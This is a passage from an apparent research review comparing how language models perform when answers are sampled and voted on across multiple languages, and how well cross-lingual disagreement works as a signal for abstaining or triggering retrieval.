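Diskind and colleagues ran this control for accuracy. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two sets of facts. One set was widely documented, and the other was covered by Wikipedia in only one of the test languages. Each model always gave its final answer in the language of the question.

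| Accuracy | Widely documented facts | Facts documented in one language |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer in the question's language | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| 13 reasoned answers in the question's language, combined | 61.2% | 50.6% |
| Answers worked out in different languages, combined | 72.3% | 54.0% |
| Right answer in at least one of these languages | 86.3% | 79.3% |

Using different languages was clearly better on the widely documented facts. On these, a single reasoned answer in the question's language scored 62.1%, and repeating it did not improve the score. The last row partly reflects luck, since more attempts give more chances to be right, but it suggests that combining the answers often discards a right one.

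Asking the model to identify the language a fact comes from and then answer through that language did nearly as well with only one answer, at 70.4% and 53.1%. This takes much less compute, but a single answer provides no agreement score for deciding when to abstain.

Equal-sized votes on reasoning tasks give less consistent results. On school mathematics, *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025) found that Gemma 2 9B scored 90.8% with a vote over 11 languages and 88.0% with ten English samples. On difficult science questions, *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) found that four languages beat four repeats or paraphrases only if the researchers picked the best combination of languages, and that a random combination did worse.

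In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether given answers were correct. On a test of cause and effect, a vote across languages scored 49.0%, about chance, while a vote across samples in one language scored 59.0%. On exam questions, the vote across languages scored higher, but by only one point. They also found that at least one judgement was right more often with several languages than with several samples. But because there are only two possible judgements, one must be right whenever they disagree, so even random judgements would do well on that measure.

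None of these comparisons tests abstention. Feng and colleagues come closest, because their own-language feedback also used three comments. Feedback in related languages beat it by 6.5 to 11.4 points in all four low-resource comparisons in the table. But the comments review a single answer, so these results don't show whether agreement between answers is a better signal across languages than within one.

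Feng and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement among answers sampled in one language is a less reliable signal for abstaining when that language is low-resource. On Belebele, abstaining when such samples disagreed scored 81% in high-resource languages and 46% in low-resource ones, while using feedback in related languages scored 79% and 64%. Sun and colleagues' version also did better with several languages than with one in all six combinations of model and test, but the comparison was uneven. If Sun and colleagues used three related languages, as Feng and colleagues did, the multilingual vote had nine verdicts and the single-language vote only three.

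A system can also respond to disagreement by searching for the answer instead of abstaining. In *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer six paraphrases of each question in English and Chinese, and searched the web if too few of the English and Chinese answer pairs matched. This method was 74.0% accurate on yes-or-no questions, compared with 71.0% for a method based on sampling and 61.4% for ChatGPT alone. Comparing ChatGPT's answers with a Qwen model's instead gave 72.4%, and combining both comparisons gave 75.6%. With 500 questions, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

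A second model may expose errors that the first makes in every language. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that disagreement between models reliably identified confident but wrong answers. But different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes were more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so disagreement may become less useful for detecting errors as models improve.

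Efforts to make models consistent across languages could weaken the signal too. Diskind and colleagues found that working through several languages raised agreement between a model's final answers from 49.8% to 74.1%, six points more than its higher accuracy would predict. Since right answers should always match each other and never match wrong ones, the extra six points must come from wrong answers that now match, apart from grading errors. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) trains models directly for such agreement. If this training also makes wrong answers match, comparing languages will catch fewer errors.
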